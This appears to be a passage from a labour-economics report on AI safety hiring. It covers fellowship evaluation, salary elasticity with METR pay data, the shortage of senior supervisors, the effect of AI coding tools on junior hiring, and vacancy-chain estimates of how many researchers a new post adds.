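The number of researchers that fellowships add depends on who would otherwise have filled the posts. In the mixed-hiring case from the first section, 100 new jobs added 67 researchers. Suppose that fellowships now train enough people to take another 10% of posts. If those posts would otherwise have stayed empty, the 100 jobs add 83 researchers. If existing researchers would have moved into them, the jobs add 74. If other newcomers would have taken them, the total stays at 67, and the fellowships change only which newcomers are hired.

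The last case is probably the most common for junior research jobs, since applicants are already plentiful and a few months of training can't provide the experience employers often want. The shortage of mentors also limits how many juniors employers can take on. Training is more likely to fill empty posts in areas where few people have the right skills. Żurek names AI security as one such area, with strong demand and very few programmes.

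### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

To separate the effect of its training from that of selection, a programme could compare how many applicants just above and just below its cut-off were in the field 18 months later, as suggested earlier for job finalists. Researchers have studied early-career grants and start-up accelerators this way. The method is called regression discontinuity when it uses applicants' exact scores around the cut-off.

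Thomas-Walters looked for such a study at 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and Anthropic's fellowship, and found that none had published any comparison group. Only two gave the response rate behind their claims about results. Only AI Safety Camp had published a full external assessment, which warned that participants might have got into research without the camp. ML4Good, which runs short training courses and wasn't among the 17, responded by publishing its own impact assessment and said it would try to include rejected applicants when it assessed its next cohort. Kidd said the funder Coefficient Giving had studied MATS's impact in detail, but it hasn't published the results.

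The 63 people on MATS's summer 2026 waiting list are a suitable comparison group for its participants. Mentors wanted them too, and applications are a poor guide to small differences between candidates. In three cohorts, applicants' coding test results helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them, partly because mentors rated only people who had passed selection. Comparing applicants just above and below the earlier automated cut-off would be much less useful, because those who barely passed it almost never got an offer.

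The samples are small, though. If 80% of the 126 people with offers and 60% of the 63 on the waiting list were in the field later, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 14 points either way. MATS could detect a 20-point effect but would probably miss a 10-point one. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes pooling several programmes' data.

Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good raised a different objection, that a typical cohort of 15 exists mainly for its three best participants, who may have more impact than the other 12 combined. Comparing applicants near the cut-off wouldn't measure the effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Either could be right, but the study would still help funders decide whether to fund ten more places.

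Kidd objected mainly to a stricter test that another commenter suggested, in which MATS would choose fellows at random from its best applicants. Mentors volunteer their time and might refuse fellows they hadn't chosen, and the most important results could take 6 to 18 months to appear. Following past applicants avoids the first problem and largely avoids the second, because that time has already passed for the older cohorts.

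Two problems would remain. First, some people on the waiting list will attend another fellowship or get into MATS the next time, so the comparison would measure the effect of one place at MATS rather than of training in general. Second, a fellow may take a job that someone on the waiting list would otherwise have got. That would widen the gap between the two groups, so the study could show a large effect even though the field hadn't grown. To check for this, researchers would have to ask employers whether they would have hired someone else if the fellow hadn't applied, and if so, whom.

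## What salaries reveal about the supply of researchers

Salaries can help show how new jobs affect the field as a whole, beyond what a job or fellowship does for individual applicants. If the number of people able and willing to do AI safety work were fixed, more money would raise pay without adding researchers, because employers could only bid against each other for the same people. If higher pay attracts people from other work, some of the money pays for additional researchers.

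How many more workers higher pay attracts depends on the supply elasticity, s, defined earlier as the percentage rise in willing workers when pay rises by one percent. Higher pay also reduces the number of workers employers want. The demand elasticity, d, is the percentage fall in that number when pay rises by one percent.

Suppose that employers get new funding and want X% more workers at current pay. There aren't enough to go round, so pay rises by some percentage w. The number of people willing to work then grows by s × w, while higher pay reduces the growth in the number employers want to X − d × w. Pay stops rising when the two are equal:

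s × w = X − d × w

Pay therefore rises by X / (s + d), and the workforce grows by sX / (s + d). The share of the rise in demand that becomes extra workers is

s / (s + d).

Take d = 1, which means that employers spend the same total on salaries whatever each worker costs. If demand rises by 12% and s is 0.2, pay rises by 10% and the workforce by 2%, so only 17% of the extra demand becomes workers. If s is 3, pay rises by 3% and the workforce by 9%, which is 75% of the extra demand. (The arithmetic is approximate and works best for small changes.)

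When s is 0.2, employers want 12 more workers for every 100 they have, but get only two. They give up on the other ten posts because pay has risen. In a vacancy chain, these are the posts that employers close or never fill, and they may be at a different organisation from the one that received the money.

The result also depends on d. If employers keep hiring almost regardless of cost, so that d is only 0.2, additional workers fill half of the extra demand even when s is 0.2, but pay has to rise by 30% to attract them. A rich company might behave like this, while a nonprofit with a fixed grant is closer to d = 1.

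### What government money did to scientists' pay

The best-known test of this idea is the economist Austan Goolsbee's 1998 paper *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, which compares changes in scientists' pay with changes in U.S. federal research spending. Its wage data come from the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households. Most research spending goes to salaries, so if few new scientists appear when the government spends more, much of the extra money has to go to existing scientists.

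Federal research spending grew by 11% as a share of GDP during the defence build-up of 1980–84, and Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999), which gives the period of Goolsbee's study as 1968 to 1994, reports that electrical, mechanical and metallurgical engineers also gained, but civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, didn't. A general rise in engineers' pay therefore probably doesn't explain the pattern.

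Forbes ASAP also reported that most of the money went into higher salaries. Goolsbee's conclusion was more moderate: conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, higher pay absorbed a serious share of the apparent benefit, but about 67 to 77% of it remained.

Goolsbee also argued that the spending hurt employers who received none of it. A computer manufacturer without a federal contract still had to pay its electrical engineers more, so it could afford less research. A safety nonprofit is in a similar position when a frontier lab raises salaries.

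*Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Paul Romer, 2000) applies the same reasoning to research subsidies. Spending on research is roughly the number of researchers multiplied by their average wage, so spending can double without adding anyone if wages double. A subsidy lets any single firm hire more scientists, but firms can't all do so if the total number of scientists is fixed. Romer separates this from the more familiar worry that firms use subsidies to pay for research they would have done anyway, because even if every subsidised dollar is extra spending, it can all go into higher wages.

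Romer thought the government should therefore pay to train more scientists, and that universities were part of the problem. He had a research assistant ask 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, as a prospective student would. None sent salary figures for their graduates, whereas seven of ten business schools included them in their application packs. Students who don't know what a job pays can't respond when the pay rises. Among other things, Romer proposed grants to universities to increase the share of students taking science degrees, and new fellowships for graduate students.

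Even in Romer's data, the supply of scientists from abroad was much less fixed than the supply at home. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates American universities awarded each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 for US citizens and doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 for foreigners. Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, accepts that extra demand can push up pay in the short run, but considers a completely fixed supply unlikely because scientists can come from abroad. AI safety employers can recruit abroad too. AISI sponsors visas for technical staff, and a METR advert offered help with a type of American work visa exempt from the annual cap.

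### Later estimates disagree

The lowest recent estimates come from Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*. They used American patent applications from 1970 to 2019 to count the inventors in each of about 130 technical fields, and estimated the payoff to inventing from how share prices moved when a patent was announced. Newcomers to a field reduce the payoff for everyone in it, which can hide how strongly people respond, so the paper relies on changes in payoffs that came from the value of patents and the size of the firms that owned them.

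A 1% rise in a field's payoff attracted only 0.14% more inventors, and the response weakened from 0.17% before 1996 to 0.07% afterwards. Over ten-year periods it was somewhat stronger, at 0.12 to 0.3%. The response also varied widely between fields, and in electronic circuitry a 1% rise attracted 2.27% more inventors. The same paper cites a survey of undergraduates in which a 1% rise in an occupation's expected earnings made students 0.74% more likely to expect to choose it.

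Estimates for single employers are much higher. Lehr estimated that a firm would lose about 26% of its inventors if it cut their pay by 10%. The table converts each estimate into the share of extra demand that would result in additional workers if d were 1.

| Who responds to pay | Supply elasticity | Share that becomes workers |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors choosing a field, year to year | 0.14 | 12% |
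| Inventors choosing a field, over ten years | 0.12–0.3 | 11–23% |
| Students choosing an occupation | 0.74 | 43% |
| Inventors choosing an employer | 2.6 | 72% |

The last row is consistent with the first two because most people who leave a firm over pay can join another firm in the same field, which makes them movers in this report's terms. An AI safety nonprofit might raise its salaries, fill every post and conclude that supply is plentiful, even though the field had gained nobody. The relevant figures are therefore those for whole fields and occupations.

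Patent values are only a rough proxy for pay, since an inventor may see little of the money a patent earns. If so, inventors respond more strongly to their own pay than the elasticity of 0.14 suggests. Moving into AI safety from machine learning may also be easier than moving between most patent classes, because much of the knowledge carries over. The true elasticity for AI safety could easily be several times 0.14, but the patent data give good reason to doubt a short-run figure as high as 3.

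### Pay at METR

METR is a good place to look for rising pay because it has advertised similar jobs for several years and says it can't find enough people. Its oldest available adverts are undated but were online by May 2024. They offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 and research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. The 2026 figures come from three METR listings: *Member of Technical Staff, Research*; *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a later listing of the same job; and *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*.

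| Role | Date | Advertised pay | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | By May 2024 | $158,000–365,000 | $262,000 |
| Research engineer | By May 2024 | $180,000–420,000 | $300,000 |
| Another technical role | By May 2024 | $209,000–555,000 | $382,000 |
| Researcher | March 2026 | $250,000–450,000 | $350,000 |
| Researcher | June 2026 | $286,000–503,000 | $394,000 |
| Evaluation staff | August 2026 | $286,000–503,000 | $395,000 |

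The midpoint of the latest salary range for researchers is 51% higher than that of the first range for research scientists, from about two years earlier. But it is only 31% above the midpoint of the earlier range for engineers, and 3% above that of the third role, whose top salary was higher than any in the 2026 adverts. Ordinary wage inflation also accounts for part of any rise.

The bottom of METR's salary range for research scientists rose by 81% and the top by 38%. If junior researchers are plentiful and experienced ones are scarce, you would expect the top to rise faster. METR may have stopped advertising for less experienced researchers, in which case some of the rise reflects a change in whom it wants to hire.

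Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a nearly fixed supply. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 51% pay rise would attract only about 9% more people. The technical field would grow by 35–59% in two years at the rates estimated earlier (16–26% a year). If pay alone had caused that growth, the elasticity would be between 0.7 and 1.1, or higher if pay rose by less than 51%.

But pay was certainly not the only cause. Growing interest in AI safety would have led more people to want these jobs at the old salaries, and the calculation counts them all as a response to higher pay. Rising pay elsewhere in AI creates an error in the other direction. If a product team's salaries rose by 40% over the same period, METR's offer became only slightly more attractive. The calculation also applies one employer's pay to the whole field and uses growth rates from slightly earlier years.

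### Money without enough people to hire

*年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (金融界, August 2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story, reported that METR had 35 staff and was struggling to hire even at salaries of up to $503,000. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said it could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but the supply of people held it back. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study.

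Barnes was also talking to a news site that potential recruits might read, so the interview was partly an advert. But a nonprofit usually has a reason to tell the public it needs money, so a founder who says it doesn't is more believable.

METR could offer higher salaries to attract more researchers, and its March advert said it would consider paying exceptional researchers much more than the stated range. But a higher offer to a new recruit can force an employer to raise everyone else's pay. Suppose METR could attract one more researcher by offering $520,000 instead of $500,000, but had to give each of its 35 existing staff a $20,000 rise. Hiring that researcher would cost $1.22 million a year, including $700,000 in rises for existing staff. An employer can therefore have a real shortage even when somewhat higher pay would attract more people.

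METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top labs. Its president, Chris Painter, said that its salaries were close to those at AI companies but that it couldn't offer equity, meaning shares in the employer. Suppose a lab and METR both paid an engineer a salary of $400,000, and the lab added shares worth $300,000 a year. The engineer would give up 43% of their total pay by moving to METR. Government institutes are further behind, since AISI pays less than companies even before equity.

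### Whether high pay shows a shortage of safety researchers

METR's salaries may be weak evidence about the supply of AI safety researchers, because many of its staff could work as engineers elsewhere and employers throughout the technology industry are competing for them. Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026) describes Serval, an AI start-up trying to fill 100 engineering posts. It offered a $30,000 signing bonus, a $10,000 holiday, and $30,000 to any employee who referred a successful candidate. METR would have to pay engineers well in such a market even if it had plenty of suitable applicants.

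A better test, based on Goolsbee's comparison between kinds of engineer, would compare pay growth for safety researchers and for equally experienced people who make models more capable, ideally at the same lab. If safety researchers were unusually scarce, their pay should have risen faster. METR says it matches the labs' base salaries, which gives no sign of a premium for safety work.

If safety pay does just follow the wider market, that is fairly good news for growth, because safety employers could recruit from that much larger market. The ten companies in the Zeki data described earlier employed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering, while McAleese counted 604 technical safety FTEs. If 1% of those 20,900 switched to safety, the technical field would grow by about a third. If a 10% rise in safety pay, with pay elsewhere unchanged, persuaded only 0.3% to switch, the field would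 gain about 63 people, or 10%, which is an elasticity of roughly 1.

Employers already turn most applicants away. One safety employer received 670 applications for a single role, so plenty of people are willing to do the work at current pay. The formula assumes that anyone willing to take a job can do it. For AI safety, s should instead measure how many more people an employer would accept when pay rises. A higher salary might bring in 1,000 applicants instead of 670 without attracting anyone else the employer would hire. It might also attract an experienced engineer who would never have applied at the old salary, and who could be worth more than the other 329 additional applicants.

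Where acceptable applicants are already queueing, though, a new post can add a researcher without any rise in pay. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance. The number of posts or the employer's caution limits hiring for jobs like that, and the supply elasticity hardly matters. High salaries for the few people every employer wants are then a poor guide to the rest of the market.

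AISI's growth and the MATS alumni who would have attended without a stipend suggest that many people also accept lower pay because they care about the work. These people may barely respond to a pay rise, because they would have taken the job anyway, but they do respond to new jobs. A low supply elasticity therefore doesn't prove that new jobs add few researchers.

Many of the most committed people would have found another safety job anyway, so hiring them only moves them between employers. Pay probably matters more to undecided people, such as an engineer with a family to support who would do safety work for $250,000 but not for $150,000. Higher pay can also keep researchers in the field who would otherwise leave for a product team.

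Things other than pay could also change supply. Painter thought more company staff might join METR if governments set clear rules for auditing AI, and that the field could then grow very quickly. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, is less optimistic. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature in November 2026 would require yearly audits of AI companies and independent assessments of catastrophic risk about every four months. Irwin reports that there aren't enough people with the right skills for this work. Training more could take longer than many supporters of such laws realise.

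A law like that would also provide evidence that METR's adverts can't, because it would raise demand on a known date, for reasons mostly unrelated to how many researchers had become interested in safety. The defence build-up that Goolsbee studied did the same. If auditors' pay then rose much faster than that of similar engineers, and most of the auditors came from METR and the labs' safety teams, the supply would look close to fixed. If they came from banks, software companies and accountancy firms for only slightly higher pay, the supply would look much more responsive to pay.

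## How the shortage of experienced researchers limits growth

METR can't find enough researchers even at very high salaries, while other safety employers get hundreds of applications for a single post. Most of those applicants don't have the experience METR needs. A junior researcher needs some of a senior researcher's time every week, so an organisation with the money to hire ten juniors can't make use of them if nobody is free to supervise them.

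The number of applications also overstates how many people are competing. Suppose 100 posts attract 400 applications each, and everyone applies for 20 posts. Then there are 2,000 applicants, or 20 per post instead of 400, which is still a lot. A reader of *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* pointed out that an employer with several hundred applicants picks one and turns away others who are about as good. Some of those turned away eventually give up and work in another field.

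Few job adverts are aimed at beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected all 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations had open on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were accessible to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles such as director or chief of staff. The 69 jobs include some outside research, and a one-day count exaggerates the share of posts that are slow to fill. If employers opened equal numbers of junior and senior posts but took one month to fill each junior post and six months to fill each senior one, six in seven open posts on any day would be senior. On the other hand, according to the site, employers never advertise many of their senior jobs.

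### What employers say they lack

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. Their organisations, which MATS chose using its own knowledge of the field, included labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. The main finding was that technical organisations have too few people who can supervise. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops, so employers look for people who need little supervision, and these are usually already senior.

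The shortage of experienced researchers helps explain why employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. A hire who needs constant help costs a salary and also takes up the time of a supervisor, and employers can't easily hire more supervisors. They therefore rely heavily on references from researchers they trust. Even a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell whether someone can do good work without close supervision.

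MATS describes its write-up as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't report how many of the 23 people named supervision as their main problem. MATS trains juniors for these employers and asked for donations at the end of the write-up. But the finding isn't very convenient for MATS, since it suggests that training more juniors won't help much unless some of them soon become supervisors. Supervision wasn't the constraint at some larger organisations, which had people with time to supervise more staff but couldn't get approval for the posts.

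MATS had found a milder version of the problem in early 2024, when yams, Jones and colleagues conducted 31 interviews. They found that the common claim that a lack of research leaders was holding the field back was only partly true. It applied mainly to mid-sized organisations, which often needed good managers more than people with new ideas. Most employers wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly within an existing research programme. They still did in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years. I wouldn't put much weight on that forecast, because the 2024 interviewees' predictions about future needs were inconsistent.

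Estimates of how many people one manager can handle vary a lot. In the discussion of the 2024 findings, one of the report's contributors estimated that hiring one manager makes room for 5 to 10 researchers. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that some managers at the labs each had 10 to 20 people. A manager can't closely train 20 beginners, so a team that size works only if most of its members can run their own projects. Kidd said that fast-growing organisations ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management, and whether the candidate could soon do some of the managing.

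Employers can ease the limit on supervision by having each supervisor take on more people, though training would probably suffer, or by dividing the work differently. By 2024, for example, DeepMind had separated people managers from research leads, which lets someone without a research vision take over part of a supervisor's job.

### How fast the senior pool can grow

Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers who each supervise three juniors. Every year 10% of the juniors become senior and 5% of the seniors leave. After a year the field has 100 + 30 − 5 = 125 seniors.

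The senior pool therefore grows, but at a limited rate. If employers want 200 seniors by the end of that year, they have to fill 75 posts from outside the field or leave them empty. Higher pay might persuade the five leavers to stay, but employers would still be 70 short. Each empty senior post also means three fewer places for juniors, so if all 75 stayed empty, the field would employ 300 fewer people, 225 of them juniors.

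More generally, if each senior supervises k juniors, a share g of juniors become senior each year and a share l of seniors leave, the senior pool grows by

kg − l

a year, as long as employers keep refilling the junior posts. The table shows how sensitive this is. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Juniors per senior | Juniors promoted each year | Seniors who leave each year | Seniors after one year | Years to double |
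|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 10% | 5% | 125 | 3.1 |
| Twice as many juniors | 6 | 10% | 5% | 155 | 1.6 |
| Twice as many juniors, half the chance of promotion | 6 | 5% | 5% | 125 | 3.1 |
| More seniors leave | 3 | 10% | 15% | 115 | 5.0 |
| Half as many juniors | 1.5 | 10% | 5% | 110 | 7.3 |

If each senior researcher supervises twice as many juniors but each junior learns half as fast, the supply of experienced researchers grows no faster. This is a risk when managers have 18 direct reports, although a capable junior may learn plenty from colleagues.

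Nobody seems to have measured the real promotion rate, but 10% is probably too low. It implies that people spend an average of ten years as juniors, and AI safety is a young field where some people lead teams within a few years. If 20% of juniors became senior each year, the pool would reach 155, and employers who wanted 200 would be 45 short instead of 75.

The model also shows how a field can be short of seniors and still turn away most newcomers. In the starting case, 270 juniors remain after a year's promotions, and the 125 seniors can supervise 375 juniors, so there is room for 105 new ones. At the same ratio, a field with the 604 technical FTEs in McAleese's count would have about 160 places a year, plus replacements for any juniors who leave. By comparison, at least 2,000 people will finish fellowships in 2026.

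### When one supervisor changes jobs

In the vacancy chain formula, a supervisor's move opens one vacancy, like anyone else's, but in practice it can affect several other jobs. Suppose a senior researcher with three juniors leaves a nonprofit for a new institute, and the nonprofit can't replace her. If one junior finds another safety job and two leave the field, the field loses two people.

When a researcher who supervises three juniors moves to a new institute, the field loses three supervised places if she works alone there, and gains two if she supervises five juniors. A new organisation therefore adds most when it hires people who could have supervised others but weren't doing so, such as an independent researcher or someone at a lab that wouldn't approve more posts.

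The nonprofit might also promote one of her juniors to senior researcher. It would then have two juniors and room for a third, while the institute could hire three juniors to work under her. The original group of four could grow to eight. This works only if the promoted junior was ready to supervise and had been waiting for an opening. If the junior wasn't ready, the remaining juniors would get a poor supervisor.

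Supervised places can disappear without anyone changing jobs. Kidd said that Evan Hubinger had probably done more than any other MATS mentor for fellows who wanted to develop new research directions. Hubinger no longer had time to mentor in the summer 2026 programme.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argues that many of the people METR, Redwood, AISI and Anthropic's safety teams are now hiring would do more good by founding or joining organisations that bring others into the field. That could be true of people who would otherwise supervise nobody. But if the new organisations only train more juniors, they mostly increase the number of people waiting for the same supervisors.

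### Whether experience has to come from inside the field

Whether outsiders could fill the 75 missing posts depends on the experience they require. In the 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues found that organisations often successfully hired managers with little exposure to AI safety. Researchers who run experiments could also come from other fields, but might need six months or more to learn the subject. Hiring outsiders to set new research directions was nearly impossible, because the best preparation is a long time spent thinking about AI safety.

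BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* is more encouraging to outsiders. Employers told BlueDot that applicants didn't need years of AI safety experience, since so few people have it. They would accept people with an excellent record on similar projects elsewhere who had thought seriously about the risks. BlueDot has a reason to say this, since it runs introductory courses and the article ends by recommending one.

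The experienced professionals interviewed in 2026, described in the first section, had a much harder time than BlueDot's account suggests. Nine said they didn't know which parts of their record employers cared about, and three organisations admitted that they found credentials from outside the field hard to judge. Five people involved in hiring described questions about which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had completed or which terms they knew. Such questions partly measure how long someone has spent around AI safety people. One candidate with ten years in product development was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could tell them what to build. Seven candidates eventually felt they couldn't keep trying.

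Few if any of the candidates in these interviews seem to have run a research group, so the interviews are better evidence about managers and policy staff than about researchers. They show that employers overlook some useful experience, but they don't show that the field is overlooking people who could lead alignment research.

People also disagree about how long it takes to learn the subject. Linnik and Ismaili (2026), in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, describe a senior professional who arrived with no AI safety experience, learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. One of their interviewees thought a strong project manager would struggle as a research manager without a research background, while another thought seniority mattered more. A reader suspected that people who say outsiders can learn the field in weeks have low standards.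 One successful hire can't settle the question, particularly since employers are less likely to talk about the failures.

Some readers think employers don't look widely enough for experienced people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says there are almost no groups of outsiders with experience of building a field. In the comments, its author said such people exist but are hard to find, because no community brings them together and their job titles don't identify them. A reader replied that the environmental, labour and public health movements employ tens of thousands of people who do this work, many of them on LinkedIn.

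Universities are the obvious place to recruit for research posts. Machine learning professors have usually learned to supervise research by training many doctoral students, and the conference papers described earlier suggest that many academics have already taken up safety topics. They may not want to leave a permanent job, and some would need time to learn which problems matter most. AISI's recruitment of Chris Summerfield from neuroscience suggests that even people from neighbouring subjects can contribute at a senior level.

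Frontier labs already use experience from outside the safety field for some of their safety work. According to MATS, putting a safety method into a product takes senior software engineering skills that people usually develop over years in industry, and the labs fill these engineering jobs largely from their existing staff. Like the internal transfers at Google, these moves can add experienced people to the field. So the claim that experience must come from inside the field seems mostly wrong for engineering and managing people, though it seems mostly right for setting research directions.

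### Operations and policy jobs

Outside research, employers have trouble finding suitable people even for less senior jobs. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that help people enter the field, reported that adverts for research jobs often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while adverts for other jobs often attracted hundreds of applicants, of whom five or fewer were qualified. They said the field's tightest constraint was a shortage of people who can manage programmes, projects and organisations. They were launching a programme to train such people, so they had a reason to stress the shortage.

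The number of qualified people depends heavily on what "qualified" means. Kairos and Constellation required meaningful knowledge of AI safety as well as competence and commitment. They accept that employers can usually hire outsiders for finance, legal and HR jobs, but think programme managers need to know the field. A commenter who does similar work at a think tank replied that a good manager could learn enough in two or three weeks. One of the organisers answered that it can take months and often fails, and that programme managers at small organisations make important strategic decisions every week. If the commenter is right, employers could relieve much of this shortage by no longer requiring programme managers to know the field already.

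In summer 2026 the new programme took 27 people, according to Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Two of them organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into the field.

Policy employers told MATS that they lacked people with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how officials make decisions. People mostly get government experience outside AI safety, so a new policy job is more likely than a senior alignment job to bring somebody new into the field. But policy jobs often require living in a particular capital, and sometimes require citizenship. MATS did fewer interviews about policy than about technical work.

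### How AI tools change the demand for juniors

Employers in the 2025 interviews expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They said senior engineers got much more out of AI tools because they could recognise and correct badly designed code, while juniors often accepted whatever the AI produced.

The best evidence on hiring comes from ordinary companies. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 large firms that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, from January 2023. All the firms had existing contracts with GitHub, which they reviewed on schedules set before Copilot existed, and buying Copilot was easier during a review. Raymond and Dillon could therefore compare firms with early reviews to firms with later ones. Comparing buyers with non-buyers would have been misleading, because the early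 buyers were already hiring more people.

Among firms that bought Copilot because of an early review, hiring for technical jobs fell by 29% after a year. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones didn't change. The experienced engineers they hired had about 1.3 more years of experience than those hired before. Firms didn't lay off more people, so the change affected people trying to get hired.

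AI safety teams may respond differently. They are growing quickly and have long lists of experiments to run, so faster coding could lead them to run more experiments with the same number of juniors. Today's coding agents are much more capable than Copilot was in 2023–25, so the effect could be larger now. Not every study finds that juniors lose most. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Iscenko and Millet finding that adverts for junior and senior jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022.

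AI tools have already changed what DeepMind's safety team tests applicants on. According to Farquhar and Shah, the team cares mostly about how productive an engineer will be with strong coding agents, and it expects most applicants who choose not to use them to fail its engineering interviews. This could favour some young applicants, who Kidd thought had a good chance of being better with the newest tools because they had used them constantly.

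*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that as AI makes experiments cheaper to carry out, the ability to choose the right question becomes more valuable. Africa therefore thinks funders should stop paying for more people to implement experiments. But if they did, fewer junior researchers would get the practice they need to become senior. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that, across the economy, technology that replaces beginners can reduce the future supply of the experts it makes more valuable.

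In the model above, halving the number of juniors per senior cuts the growth of the senior pool from 25% a year to 10%, so after five years the field would have 161 seniors instead of 305. AI may be doing much of the seniors' work by then. Africa's forecast that AI won't replace their judgement covers only the 18 months from March 2026.

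## Estimating what one new job adds

The evidence so far is barely good enough to put numbers into the vacancy-chain formula, A = p / (1 − qr). Here p is the chance that an open post goes to an added researcher, q is the chance that it goes to a mover, and r is the chance that the mover's old employer reopens the post they left. Nobody seems to have measured any of these for AI safety, so every value below is a guess, though the evidence constrains some guesses much more than others.

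### Three kinds of post

For a junior research post at a government institute, p is probably between 0.3 and 0.7. It can't be very low, because AISI's technical staff grew too fast to have come mainly from other safety employers. But many newcomers, like many MATS fellows, are committed enough that they would probably have found another way into the field.

Applicants are plentiful, so few junior posts should stay empty, and movers fill most of those that don't. r should also be high, because a junior mover has often just chosen between two offers, and the employer they turned down was already trying to hire someone. The low value of 0.7 allows for hiring freezes and nonprofits that run out of money.

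A senior safety post at a frontier lab is much less likely to bring in somebody new. Most of the senior recruits described earlier already worked in the field, and employers said outsiders could almost never set new research directions. But labs do hire some outsiders. Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Jacob Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, won the most prestigious award in mathematics and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Many experienced professionals also want to move into AI safety. *Lateral Workshop Applications* (Jacob) reports that a three-day workshop for them got more than 700 applications and had no room for some of the best candidates. Probably few of the applicants could lead alignment research, so 0.3 is a generous upper value for p. The lower value is 0.05.

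A rich lab can fill nearly any post eventually, but the nonprofit or university that its recruit left has more trouble filling the vacancy. In 2025 Beth Barnes told 80,000 Hours that METR was struggling to find even a senior software engineer. Some people she considered fairly senior had chosen a company instead because they wanted more senior mentorship, when METR had hoped they would mentor others. The formula gives every post in a chain the same values, so q has to average over the lab and these less wealthy employers. The table assumes that 10 to 35% of senior posts stay empty. The range for r is 0.5 to 0.9, because some safety teams closed when their leaders left, but labs in general hire more people than they lose.

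The last case is a nonprofit that two senior researchers found, with four junior posts under them. The founders already work in the field, so their own new posts add nobody directly. Each founder's old post reopens with chance r, and then adds as many researchers as any other senior post. If the junior posts behave like the institute's, the nonprofit adds

2 × r × A(senior) + 4 × A(junior).

| Post | Case | p | q | r | Stays empty | Added researchers |
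|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, government institute | Low | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 10% | 0.52 |
| Junior, government institute | High | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Senior, frontier lab | Low | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 35% | 0.07 |
| Senior, frontier lab | High | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.65 |
| Nonprofit, six posts | Low | as above | as above | as above | as above | 2.1 |
| Nonprofit, six posts | High | as above | as above | as above | as above | 4.8 |

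So the junior post probably adds between half a researcher and nearly a whole one. The senior post could add almost nobody or about two thirds of a researcher. If the nonprofit's six posts cost $2 million a year, its funder would pay roughly $420,000 to $930,000 a year for each researcher added.

The senior range is probably a little too low, because it assumes that everyone who moves into a senior post vacates another. Employers sometimes promote a junior instead, which leaves a junior vacancy that is easier to fill. If half of the people who move into senior posts are promoted juniors, the range becomes 0.15 to 0.74. The extra people enter as juniors, so they don't relieve the shortage of supervisors.

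The nonprofit could add fewer people than in the low case. Suppose each founder used to supervise two juniors, and the old employers close all six posts when the founders leave. The nonprofit's six jobs then only replace the six that closed, so it adds nobody. It could also add many more people than in the high case if it grows, as METR did after Barnes founded it. The founding date matters too. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, Jesse Hoogland of the research nonprofit Timaeus thought that something like its research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but more than a year later. If the whole organisation would have started a year later with the same staff, founding it early adds those researchers for only a year.

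### Which guess matters most

With every input at the middle of its range, the junior post adds 0.76 researchers and the senior post adds 0.30. The next table shows the effect of moving one input at a time from its worse value to its better one while the others stay at their midpoints. When p rises, newcomers fill posts that movers would have taken, so the share of empty posts doesn't change.

| Input changed | Junior post | Senior post |
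|---|---|---|
| p, the chance of hiring an added researcher | 0.60–0.85 | 0.10–0.45 |
| r, the chance that the old post reopens | 0.71–0.81 | 0.25–0.38 |
| Share of posts that stay empty | 0.74–0.78 | 0.26–0.36 |

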